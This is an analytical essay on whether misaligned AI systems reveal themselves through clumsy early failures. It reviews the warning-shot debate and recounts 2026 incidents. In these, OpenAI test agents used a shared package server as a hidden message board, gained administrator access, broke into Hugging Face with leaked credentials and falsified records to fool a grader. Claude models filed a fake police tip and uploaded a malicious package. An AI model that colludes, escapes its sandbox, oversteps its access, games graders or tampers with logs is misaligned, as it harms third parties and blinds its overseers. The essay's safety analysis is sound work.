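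Goertzel's thesis is about AI systems that end up with good values, whereas the sordid stumble is about systems that don't and that give themselves away. A post by Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, and a co-author describes how this would happen. At first the AI knows neither people nor their values. People check its progress as it learns about both, and at some point it may try to lie about its values or its abilities. Because it is inexperienced, it lies badly, and people catch it and raise the alarm. It would have to be extraordinarily capable to lie well the first time, without any practice that gives it away.

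Bostrom and Goertzel could agree that a system will be a bad liar before it is a good one. They disagree about how long that stage lasts and how obvious the misalignment is during it. Suppose people catch each bad lie with probability *q*, and the system tells *n* lies before it becomes skilled. The chance that they catch at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If they catch one lie in twenty and the system tells a hundred, that chance is 99 per cent. With only five lies, it drops to 23 per cent. But if people catch half the lies, five are enough for a 97 per cent chance. The inputs are invented, and the results are a little too optimistic because the formula treats the lies as independent, whereas people who miss one lie will often miss the next for the same reason.

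Two of Goertzel's conditions look doubtful. A large general model answering a simple request may have plenty of spare capacity, and its teachers may be inconsistent. According to LessWrong, many tasks also reward a system for becoming more capable, while few reward it for having exactly human goals. If so, a system could become skilled at deception as a by-product of other training, well before it acquires good values.

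David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, is much more optimistic. Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves well in training in order to pursue different goals later. Wheaton lists four properties that a model would need first. He thinks two of them, long-term goals and an understanding of its own situation, are very unlikely to develop during pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The outcome of later training then depends on the order in which the properties appear, and he considers the dangerous orders unlikely. If he is right, skilled deceivers will be rare. That would remove one objection to the early-warning argument, but it would not mean that clumsy attempts will happen.

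### A newsfeed that never starts lying

Armstrong and his co-author reject the sordid stumble. In their example, a company chooses the news that billions of people see. Critics accuse it of manipulation, so it promises to show only unbiased stories. Readers can label each story "biased" or "unbiased", and the company trains a system to get as many "unbiased" labels as possible.

The readers have their own biases, so the system learns to show each one whatever looks fair to that person. It learns this from the beginning, while it is still very simple. Then the company, worried that the system is short-sighted, bases its reward on the labels it collects over a month.

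A reader gives story *s* a bias score *b*(*s*, *w*), where *w* is the reader's beliefs that day. The system chooses stories to minimise the expected total of these scores across all readers and all days up to some horizon. Today's story can change *w*, and therefore tomorrow's scores. With a horizon of one day, the system can do no better than match stories to existing beliefs, but with a horizon of a month it may achieve a lower total by changing them.

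The manipulation develops in four steps.

1. By chance, the system finds that certain readers, perhaps those with strong political prejudices, are easy to satisfy with certain stories.
2. It detects that some stories strongly shift what a reader believes.
3. It learns to push whole types of readers towards the beliefs that make them easy to satisfy.
4. With enough experience, it extends this to everyone, as a single strategy that adapts to the reader.

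The system might learn to plant a clearly biased story among twenty others, so that the others look fair by comparison. A reader who would otherwise label 14 of 21 stories "unbiased" might then label 20 that way. The same trick works on readers with opposite politics if the system changes the planted story. With billions of readers, it could find this trick by trial and error, starting with the most suggestible people and adjusting the method for the rest.

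The system does not go from honesty to lying at any step, so there is no early period of clumsy lying in which people could catch it. It does fail sometimes. For example, a planted story might annoy a reader, who labels all 21 stories "biased", but the company would see only an unhappy reader and a poor selection of news.

Armstrong and his co-author think a system could learn to hide its abilities in much the same way. Suppose it secretly writes news summaries until whistleblowers reveal that no human was involved. Readers feel tricked and give it angry feedback. It gradually learns that they prefer summaries that are obviously machine-written, so it writes worse ones. Anyone who judged its ability by its prose would then underestimate it, although the system never planned to mislead them.

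Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* makes a related argument about a far more capable system called Alex. Human judges make systematic errors, so in many situations deceit earns Alex more reward than honesty. Alex understands how its developers train it and can exploit those errors deliberately, while the newsfeed system responds to the same incentive without that understanding.

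The newsfeed example mainly challenges the third premise, that most attempts fail and people notice them. It also challenges the first, because the newsfeed system is rewarded only for people's reactions and so learns about them from the start, whereas the cloud agent learned about servers long before it took finance departments into account. It is debatable whether the newsfeed system counts as seeking power, since it gains influence that nobody meant it to have but has no plan to do so for most of the story.

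A commenter on the post suggests that developers could still catch such a system by building a test world with simulated readers and a way to detect any manipulation of them. A system like the newsfeed would manipulate the simulated readers as it does the real ones, and the developers would see it. To hold back in order to win the developers' trust, as Bostrom describes, a system would need to know that it was being tested. So although a system like the newsfeed would give no warning on its own, developers might still be able to provoke one.

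### Why a theft leaves other traces

The newsfeed's deception is hard to see because the only measure of bias is the readers' opinions, which the system changes. A grab for computing power leaves evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The cloud provider sends its invoice even if the agent has persuaded the engineer that nothing is wrong. To hide the theft, the agent would also have to alter the provider's records, which is technically harder and might set off another alert.

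The two also differ in how easily a system can practise. The newsfeed system gets billions of small trials, and a failed one has almost no consequences for it. An agent that steals a credential might get one trial before an engineer shuts it down, so it has little chance to improve gradually unless its developers give it practice.

They might do so by accident. Suppose the company trains hundreds of copies of the cloud agent, rewarding them for finishing early and penalising any copy that sets off the finance department's alert. The alert goes off at £500, so copies that spend £5,000 of the company's money do badly and those that spend £450 do well. After enough rounds, the company has an agent that spends £450 a night on computing without permission and never sets off the alert, even if it has no idea that a finance department exists. Armstrong and his co-author note in passing that it would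 be disastrous to restart and adjust an AI after every alarm until the alarms stopped.

The newsfeed argument therefore applies only partly to resource grabs. Gradual training can make a grab too small to trigger an alarm, but the invoices remain, and an auditor who adds up a month of them will find the missing money.

A more capable agent could tamper with the evidence itself. In 2026 Platformer carried a forecast that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a covert and lasting "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, meaning copies that run there without the company's control. The forecaster thought it plausible that such agents would then bring more capable models into the group and compromise the company's monitoring. A theft of computing power would then be no easier to see than the newsfeed's manipulation, because the agents would control the record of it.

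### Whether a failed takeover is the warning to expect

In a 2020 exchange, three AI safety researchers extended the dispute from single AI systems to populations of them. Evan Hubinger had argued that the first advanced AI systems would be very similar. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so most organisations would use copies of an existing one, and competitors would imitate a method that had already worked. If the original was deceptive and its developers missed this in training, every copy would be deceptive too. The copies could easily coordinate, wait for a good moment and act together, leaving people no chance to recover. Hubinger therefore expected no warning by default if the systems were deceptive.

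Rohin Shah replied that this requires AI systems' collective capability to jump from barely managing any deception to carrying out a coordinated takeover. He argued that the usual reasons for expecting gradual progress in a single system also apply to a group. He thought a warning could come from a deceptive system that was incompetent and got caught, or that acted too early because its developers were about to replace it. Someone might also convincingly demonstrate that the system was misaligned.

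Hubinger denied that he was relying on a jump. He argued that a system facing replacement has less reason to gamble if its replacement will share its goals. Shah asked why misaligned systems would all have the same wrong goals. Hubinger answered that some would be exact copies, and that further training tends to preserve the goals a model already has. Early systems would also help build later ones and could influence their goals.

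Similarity between AI systems may also support the early-warning argument. Shah expected systems to share a basic design but get different further training for different jobs, so a careless one might still reveal the aims of the rest.

Daniel Kokotajlo defended Hubinger by separating three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one is yet able to take over. All three could improve smoothly. But if AI systems learn to deceive people and judge their own strength before they can take over, none will attempt a takeover until it is likely to succeed, and the first attempt people see will be the one that works. He compared this to sailors planning a mutiny, who keep quiet until enough of them have joined. The captain gets no failed mutiny as a warning, even though the sailors' strength has grown steadily.

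The argument is sound if visible blunders come before skilled concealment. The forecasting studies give some reason to doubt that today's models can estimate their own limits accurately, though Kokotajlo's claim is about far more capable systems.

Shah granted that the mutiny might be a fair picture of a world takeover, but he didn't think failed takeovers were the important case. He was thinking of something more like an AI system that tricks a chief executive into handing over the company's money. Kokotajlo objected that the executive would retaliate and probably shut the system down, so a competent system would hold back here too, unless it could get what it wanted before anyone noticed. Shah replied that, by the same reasoning, no human would ever deceive another until he could take over the world.

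They disagreed partly because they meant different things by a warning shot. Hubinger counted only cases in which a deployed system causes obvious harm in the real world, not deception that researchers find in a laboratory. Shah counted anything that could bring experts to agree. Kokotajlo had in mind events in which someone dies or millions of dollars disappear. He later distinguished "strong" warning shots, in which an AI tries and fails to take over the world, from "weak" ones, which are anything less. He expected weak ones but thought they would make people only moderately more cautious.

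Shah then gave numerical estimates for the range, assuming that progress is gradual and that nobody has solved the problem by the time systems capable of each kind of harm are doing a significant amount of work.

| Kind of warning | An example from Shah | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with some damage | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that the user would disapprove | 95% |
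| Moderate, comparable to a crime | An AI system in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major, with a lot of damage | An AI system blows up an "enemy building" and hides its plan from its designers | 60% |
| Strong | An AI system tries to arrange simultaneous coups in the major governments, and fails | 20% |

He said the last figure mostly reflected his reluctance to rule anything out. He thought the mildest warnings, which fall below the whole range, had already come. For example, a robot hand had moved in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping it. As in the newsfeed example, the deception was a false appearance, but in this case people could check where the ball was.

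### The failure the argument needs

The early-warning argument does not depend on a strong warning shot. It would be hard to defend if it did, because a system has most to gain from waiting when the aim is to take over the world, and Kokotajlo's mutiny fits that case best. The argument does not depend on a stage in which systems lie badly either. The cloud agent tells no lies, because it hasn't considered that anyone might ask. A clumsy grab like this can come before the stage that Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about, even if that stage is very short.

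A visible blunder can also come from a system that already lies well. An agent could write a convincing cover story on request and still rent four hundred machines under the company's name.

A failure's value as an early warning depends less on how much harm it does than on what it reveals about the system's aims. Kokotajlo thought that an old case of an AI whose designers had rewarded the wrong thing in a boat-racing game was already evidence that AI systems would be misaligned by default, but that it was far too minor to alarm most people. Shah called it weak evidence even for experts, since many of them expected more advanced AI to work differently. A fatal crash by Bostrom's truck would alarm everyone but reveal nothing about whether AI systems take power they weren't given.

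The useful failure lies between the two. It is a weak warning shot, about the size of Shah's embezzlement example, in which a capable system deliberately takes money, access or computing power beyond what its developers allowed. The evidence has to include records that the system did not write and did not think to change, such as a provider's invoices or another company's server logs.

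## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. The case is about the size of the embezzlement in Rohin Shah's table. Two detailed accounts of it came out on August 26, one by OpenAI and the other by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt analysed the transcripts of about 1,300 agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

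### The first message board

OpenAI ran many of its training and testing tasks in sandboxes with no internet access. Agents could still fetch software packages from an internal server running a program called Artifactory. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone, but they shared that server.

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent guessed that another agent might have a copy, so it saved a note on the server asking anyone who found the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. By May 26, agents had got onto the internet through the server, partly by using what they had read on the server.

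On June 26, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. ExploitGym measures whether a model can break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. The agents kept control for more than a week, until their traffic brought the server down late on July 4. The next day, security staff found an unauthorised account and other changes. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 6, staff switched to a rebuilt server. The switch erased the message board as a side effect, and testing resumed on July 7.

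This first episode fits the definition of a clumsy attempt quite well. The agents used their new access so heavily that they broke the service, and the people who came to repair it took the access away. But Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from this period, so we can't tell from their report whether any agent had considered the risk of losing access.

Some people at OpenAI knew about the message board when testing resumed. An internal team had seen an agent using it in late May, and had also seen agents reach the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident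 did not know about the board or the significance of the agents' communication. Their team closed the route to administrator control and removed the shared credentials.

OpenAI concedes in a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that some of these early signals should have led to an earlier response. Sabin (2026) reported the missed signs for the news site Axios in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. A month later, Marcus (2026) reproduced a summary of a *New York Times* investigation in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Two employees had emailed executives months before the incident to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time.

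### The second board and the break-in

The new ExploitGym runs involved tens of thousands of agents. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The benchmark's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the new board came from those 198.

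The agent that started the main board on July 8 had one of the impossible tasks. Its target program threw away the output of the faulty code, so there was nothing to exploit. After several hours, the agent worked this out. It had noticed other agents using the rebuilt server, and it left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the test.

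Some agents soon began to manage others. A second agent with the same impossible task, but a much larger budget, took over the first one's notes and began to assign work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents set up mailboxes and a system of holds and vetoes, and after one of them accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. They didn't always coordinate well. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when it heard none.

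Several agents wanted to see private datasets on Hugging Face, which they thought might contain clues about how ExploitGym graded its tasks. On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet, and it posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted private files from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of other agents stopped their other work and joined in, and by that afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's machines. They eventually ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets. They also gained full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories.

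At about 1:30 a.m. on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators picked out as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. On July 13, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company didn't yet know whose agents they were. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that Hugging Face had not identified the language model behind them. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

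In a separate attack on OpenAI's internal network, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster on July 19. Some of them ran on another unreleased model and got in with keys that earlier agents had left on the package server. An alert that day about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI staff to the ExploitGym runs. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face on July 21.

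OpenAI's monitoring therefore detected nothing until six days after the attack had ended, when it picked up the agents' next target. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn that they were its own. It might still have found out, because Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, and OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13. That excluded the first message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. They also couldn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

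OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they knew while writing that the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their judgement calls, but that they stand by their conclusions.

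OpenAI had locked away the research model, so the investigators couldn't question it or run experiments on it. They also couldn't read more than a small part of the material themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although it was one of the two models in the attack. It made mistakes and often took the side of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change under a harmless-sounding name, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

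OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which together covered only around 30 per cent of the agents' activity in the attack. The investigators received the nearly complete set on their third visit, and only then discovered that agents had falsified some of the records of their own actions. As a check, they had AI agents trace 100 randomly chosen messages, and 99 led back to an agent in the final set. The record of who posted what is therefore fairly reliable. The figures on the agents' goals are less reliable, because an AI model sorted the transcripts and the investigators had little time to check its work.

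### An imaginary grader

Within an hour of the first message on the main board, an agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task from public information. Another agent later confirmed that the method worked. The agents could then have submitted their flags and received full marks.

They didn't, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym. It led them to believe a grader would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that got the flag without using the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents spent days trying to find out how this imaginary grader worked and how to fool it, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls it a "failed metagame" that did nothing to improve their scores.

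In the decision model, this means that the true value of *G* was about zero, because the agents already had everything they could gain from Hugging Face. They were wrong about a piece of software in their immediate setting, which they had studied more closely than anything else, rather than about people. Detailed local awareness can evidently still be wrong about what matters most.

The agents paid much less attention to people. They often worked out how to get past automated security checks at both companies, but in the examples the investigators saw, mostly when a check blocked their next step. They rarely considered that a person might notice them, and when they did, they gave it little thought. In one of the clearer examples, an agent chose a stolen account that looked well established, so that a dataset's owner would be more likely to approve its request. Another agent considered keeping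 a method off the board until it had finished, in case someone fixed the flaw.

The agents' reactions when Hugging Face's staff locked them out on July 13 show how little some of them expected a response. At least one took the lockout for a technical fault. When its access stopped working, it guessed, according to the investigators' paraphrase, that the service was under maintenance or had too much traffic, and decided to wait until it recovered. Another told the board that a token had stopped working and carried on.

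All of this fits local awareness. However, the agents may also have ignored people because people could do very little to them. A run lasted hours or days and ended when the agent submitted its answer or used up its budget. Many of the attackers had stopped before the lockout, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until a week after it. In the model, *L* was close to zero for such an agent, so even a fully aware one would have made the attempt. The agents carefully studied only one response, a failing grade, which they did expect to suffer.

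The test for telling a blunder from a gamble could separate these explanations. The test is to remind the agents, truthfully, that staff are watching, which should deter only agents that had overlooked the staff. Outsiders can't run it because they don't have access to the research model.

### What the agents knew about the rules

Many of the agents knew that they shouldn't be attacking Hugging Face, so ignorance doesn't explain everything. Wijk and colleagues had between 10 and 30 transcripts checked for this, and agents often stated that their actions were outside their task. None of them concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the test. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but gave a reason to continue: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

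Some agents held back. One found another agent's malicious datasets and decided to avoid them. One had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to do either, although it kept using other stolen credentials. OpenAI quotes an agent that read the board, called the break-in "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Such agents were a small minority. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent soon took part in the attack.

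In another case, an agent obtained someone's email credentials and considered emailing a dataset's owner a polite request for access. It asked the board for permission. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security, and the first agent obeyed. These agents could evidently think about how a stranger would see an unwanted email. They were much less troubled by breaking into a company, perhaps because they weren't dealing with a particular person.

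Agents also treated messages from other agents as permission. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its task covered only the target program. Then another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating, and none of those agents did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others saw no way to reach a person and didn't look for one. A few took their concerns to the board instead.

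These findings fit the second premise, that some systems with local awareness and bad aims try to gain power, better than they fit an explanation based on ignorance alone. The instructions said that the agents could use only one particular flaw, and the agents discussed that limit at length while looking for ways around it. A clearer instruction might have solved the problem if they had believed that Hugging Face was part of the test. Knowing more about security teams could have made them more cautious but no more willing to respect the limit.

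### How training rewarded the behaviour

OpenAI traced some of these habits back to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original into its answer and received a reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a local social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, used them to take control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

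Those were small, successful grabs of the kind that the cloud agent's developers might reward by accident. OpenAI later found that agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment during a training run that contributed to the research model. Total unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this began with training its models to work together through an official tool. Some of them went on to do so without it.

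The more reasoning an agent did, the more likely it was to find the board and take part. OpenAI therefore describes the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent agents, and messages from other agents that distracted them from their work. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses.

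That result suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. The public product may still have the tendency, with the setting suppressing it. These findings come from OpenAI alone, because the outside investigators' questions did not cover training.

### Cheating or power-seeking

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. They found that most were more interested in the grader than in the answers to their test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, published soon after the disclosure, had reported that the agents hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers.

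| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The average agent had between three and four of these reasons. When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. These two reasons were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want to see earlier attempts to learn how the scorer had treated them.

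Nearly all of the agents were trying to cheat. Their attempt to gain access that OpenAI hadn't intended them to have also fits the definition of misaligned power-seeking, even if they wanted the access only to help them cheat.

It is harder to say whether the agents wanted access for more than this one purpose. The board's main organiser apparently didn't. It had hoped that Hugging Face's network was connected to the programs that the agents had to break into, and when others found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. (Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget.)

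The agents also showed little concern for their own survival, contrary to what instrumental convergence would suggest. Some volunteered, so that others could learn from the results, for experiments that could ruin their own runs. One tried to trigger a restart of its own environment, and its transcript ends right after the attempt. The agent in charge asked another to accept "permadeath", and it agreed to shut down its own target program, which would almost certainly make it fail its task.

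But two thirds of the agents in the sample were interested in infrastructure or credentials more generally. OpenAI found that some had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. One noted that it had drifted from its original challenge into work for the "swarm". When an agent's run was about to end, it might pass its notes to a successor, so the group could keep what it had gained after that agent's run was over. The keys that agents used to get back into OpenAI's systems on July 19 had survived in the same way.

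The attack is probably best described as cheating that turned into a search for access on behalf of a group. It is only weak evidence that the agents had large ambitions, since a pass mark on an impossible task may have been enough to motivate agents with almost nothing to lose. It does show that the agents would take another company's systems to get a pass mark.

### Tampering with the record

The agents' fear of the imaginary grader also led them to try to change the record of what they had done. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' set showed a clear interest in this. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain entries that an agent falsified. All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, though they note that more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot. They found no agent that managed to rewrite an earlier entry.

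The two accounts differ somewhat on how far this went. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use, but Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The accounts may describe different logs, or differ on what counts as affecting one. In both accounts, the agents were trying to fool the grader, and there was little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers.

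Most of the agents also left their written reasoning alone, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read it. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise models for what they write there, so the agents may have learned that nobody grades it. Much of what investigators know about the agents' motives comes from that reasoning.

These agents had hardly thought about investigators, but they developed ways to falsify records because they were worried about being graded. The same methods could mislead a person, so a clumsy system may leave unreliable evidence even if it hasn't thought about investigators. Hugging Face's records were safer evidence, since they belonged to another company and didn't affect the agents' grades.

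### Why the attack failed, and who understood it

The third premise requires that attempts to gain power fail and that people notice. This attempt succeeded technically, because the agents got deep into another company's systems, but it failed in its purpose because those systems held nothing useful about the grader. Many of the agents then stopped for unexplained reasons, and Hugging Face removed the rest. Only that removal was a counter-reaction in the sense used here, unless someone at OpenAI ended the runs on July 12 without knowing about the attack. Hugging Face might have found it much harder to evict the agents if all of their coordinators had still been running.

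OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot" and describes the behaviour as misaligned, which is roughly the diagnosis that the fourth premise requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, argues that the company still treats the problem as mostly prosaic. He also objects that its technical report quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning and includes none of its employees' reasoning. The shorter summary does quote the agents, but neither document explains why the on-call staff thought in June that the run could continue.

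OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that reads agents' reasoning as they work. The company estimates that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, which seems plausible given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. By June 27, responders had traced an alert to the message board, and the agents were still running a week later when the server went down.

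## Failures that go unnoticed or are taken for bugs

On July 18, 2026, five days after Hugging Face locked out the last of OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 entered an entirely made-up tip in a Philadelphia police web form about unsolved murders. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing someone "matching the description in the area". It left the name and contact fields blank.

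The website logged the tip as spam, and it never reached a detective. Anthropic told the police about it 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then. The police called the delay "unacceptable" in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026).

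The tip did little harm and gained the model nothing, but it bears on the third premise, that people notice the failures. Anthropic had the transcript and the website had the tip from the first day, yet nobody connected the two for more than two months.

Anthropic disclosed the case with several others on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had also run commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of their own web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It has since suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company didn't say how many incidents there were, how many transcripts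 it reviewed, or what share of runs involved such actions.

### Records that nobody reads

Anthropic found most of those cases in a review of old transcripts that it began in July. Fortune (2026) reported that the attack on Hugging Face prompted the review. The first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the search missed a fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. They included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about seven months.

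Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person would need about 77 working years to read the flagged transcripts at one a minute, so a developer that wants to read its logs has to rely on AI models for most of the reading.

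As with bad lies, a monitor that samples at random will probably catch at least one of many attempts, even if its chance of catching each one is small. If a company reviews one run in ten, and its reviewers recognise nine in ten of the power grabs they see, it has a 99 per cent chance of discovering at least one of 50 attempts. But Anthropic's first search missed an entire set of transcripts, so it would have missed every incident in that set, however many there were.

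The best evidence on how easily agents get caught comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In a later summary, METR (2026) judges that fooling monitors would be very hard for current models, which supports the third premise. However, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the study documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents tried to cover their tracks.

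METR rates each incident on two scales, overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted. Deceptiveness measures what it did to avoid detection, such as lying, erasing evidence or choosing an approach because it was less likely to get caught. The incidents useful for the early-warning argument score high on overreach and low on deceptiveness, because an agent that scores high on both has already begun to take people into account. METR could only rate incidents that somebody had found, so the number that went undetected can't be determined from these 44.

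METR's judgement about monitors is also consistent with an 81-day delay, because an agent that cannot fool a monitor may still go unnoticed if no monitor is running or the monitor covers the wrong thing. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Harvard researcher Stephen Casper was surprised to learn that OpenAI had only just added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions. Downloading a package, reading a file and trying a key can all look like ordinary work when judged one at a time.

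Automatic defences can stop an attempt without anyone learning from it. In one incident from Anthropic's first search, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of code that programmers download. A security company's scanner ran the package, which sent the company's credentials to the model, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that PyPI's security software removed the package automatically. By then 15 third parties had installed it, according to SecurityWeek.

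PyPI gets malicious uploads all the time, just as a police website gets junk tips, and nobody has to ask where each one came from. In the decision model, noticing and reversing a power grab are a single step with probability *c*, but software can reverse one without any person noticing. The agent then fails, as the argument would imply, but its developers learn nothing until somebody reads the transcript.

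### Four explanations for the same log

Suppose an engineer does read the log and sees that the cloud agent rented four hundred machines using an account nobody gave it. She has to decide why, and at least four explanations could fit.

| Explanation | What happened | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The agent had permission to rent four machines and typed two extra zeros | A limit on the order size |
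| Badly specified task | The instructions told it to use whatever it found in the configuration file | Clearer instructions |
| Cheating on a test | The agent knew that developers scored it on speed alone, and bought a better score | A score that also counts the cost |
| Misaligned power-seeking | The agent knew the account was off limits and took the machines because they were useful | A change in what the agent is willing to do |

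An event can be both cheating and power-seeking, because an agent may take power as a means of cheating. A developer who treats the event only as cheating may fix the score and leave the agent just as willing to take other people's machines for some other purpose.

In a 2025 risk report, Anthropic uses "sabotage" for a narrower danger than misalignment in general, excluding flattery of users and answers written only to pass a test. On its alignment blog, Anthropic describes "agentic misalignment" as a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a task that OpenAI had set, so it isn't obvious that they had a motivation of their own in this sense, even though the attack counts as misaligned power-seeking.

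### Telling them apart

Motives are hard to observe, but the four explanations predict different behaviour. An investigator can ask four things.

1. **Did the system know that the act was unwanted?** The evidence might be in its written reasoning, or in its answer when someone describes the same act in a separate conversation. An agent that typed two extra zeros will not have discussed whether it was allowed to.
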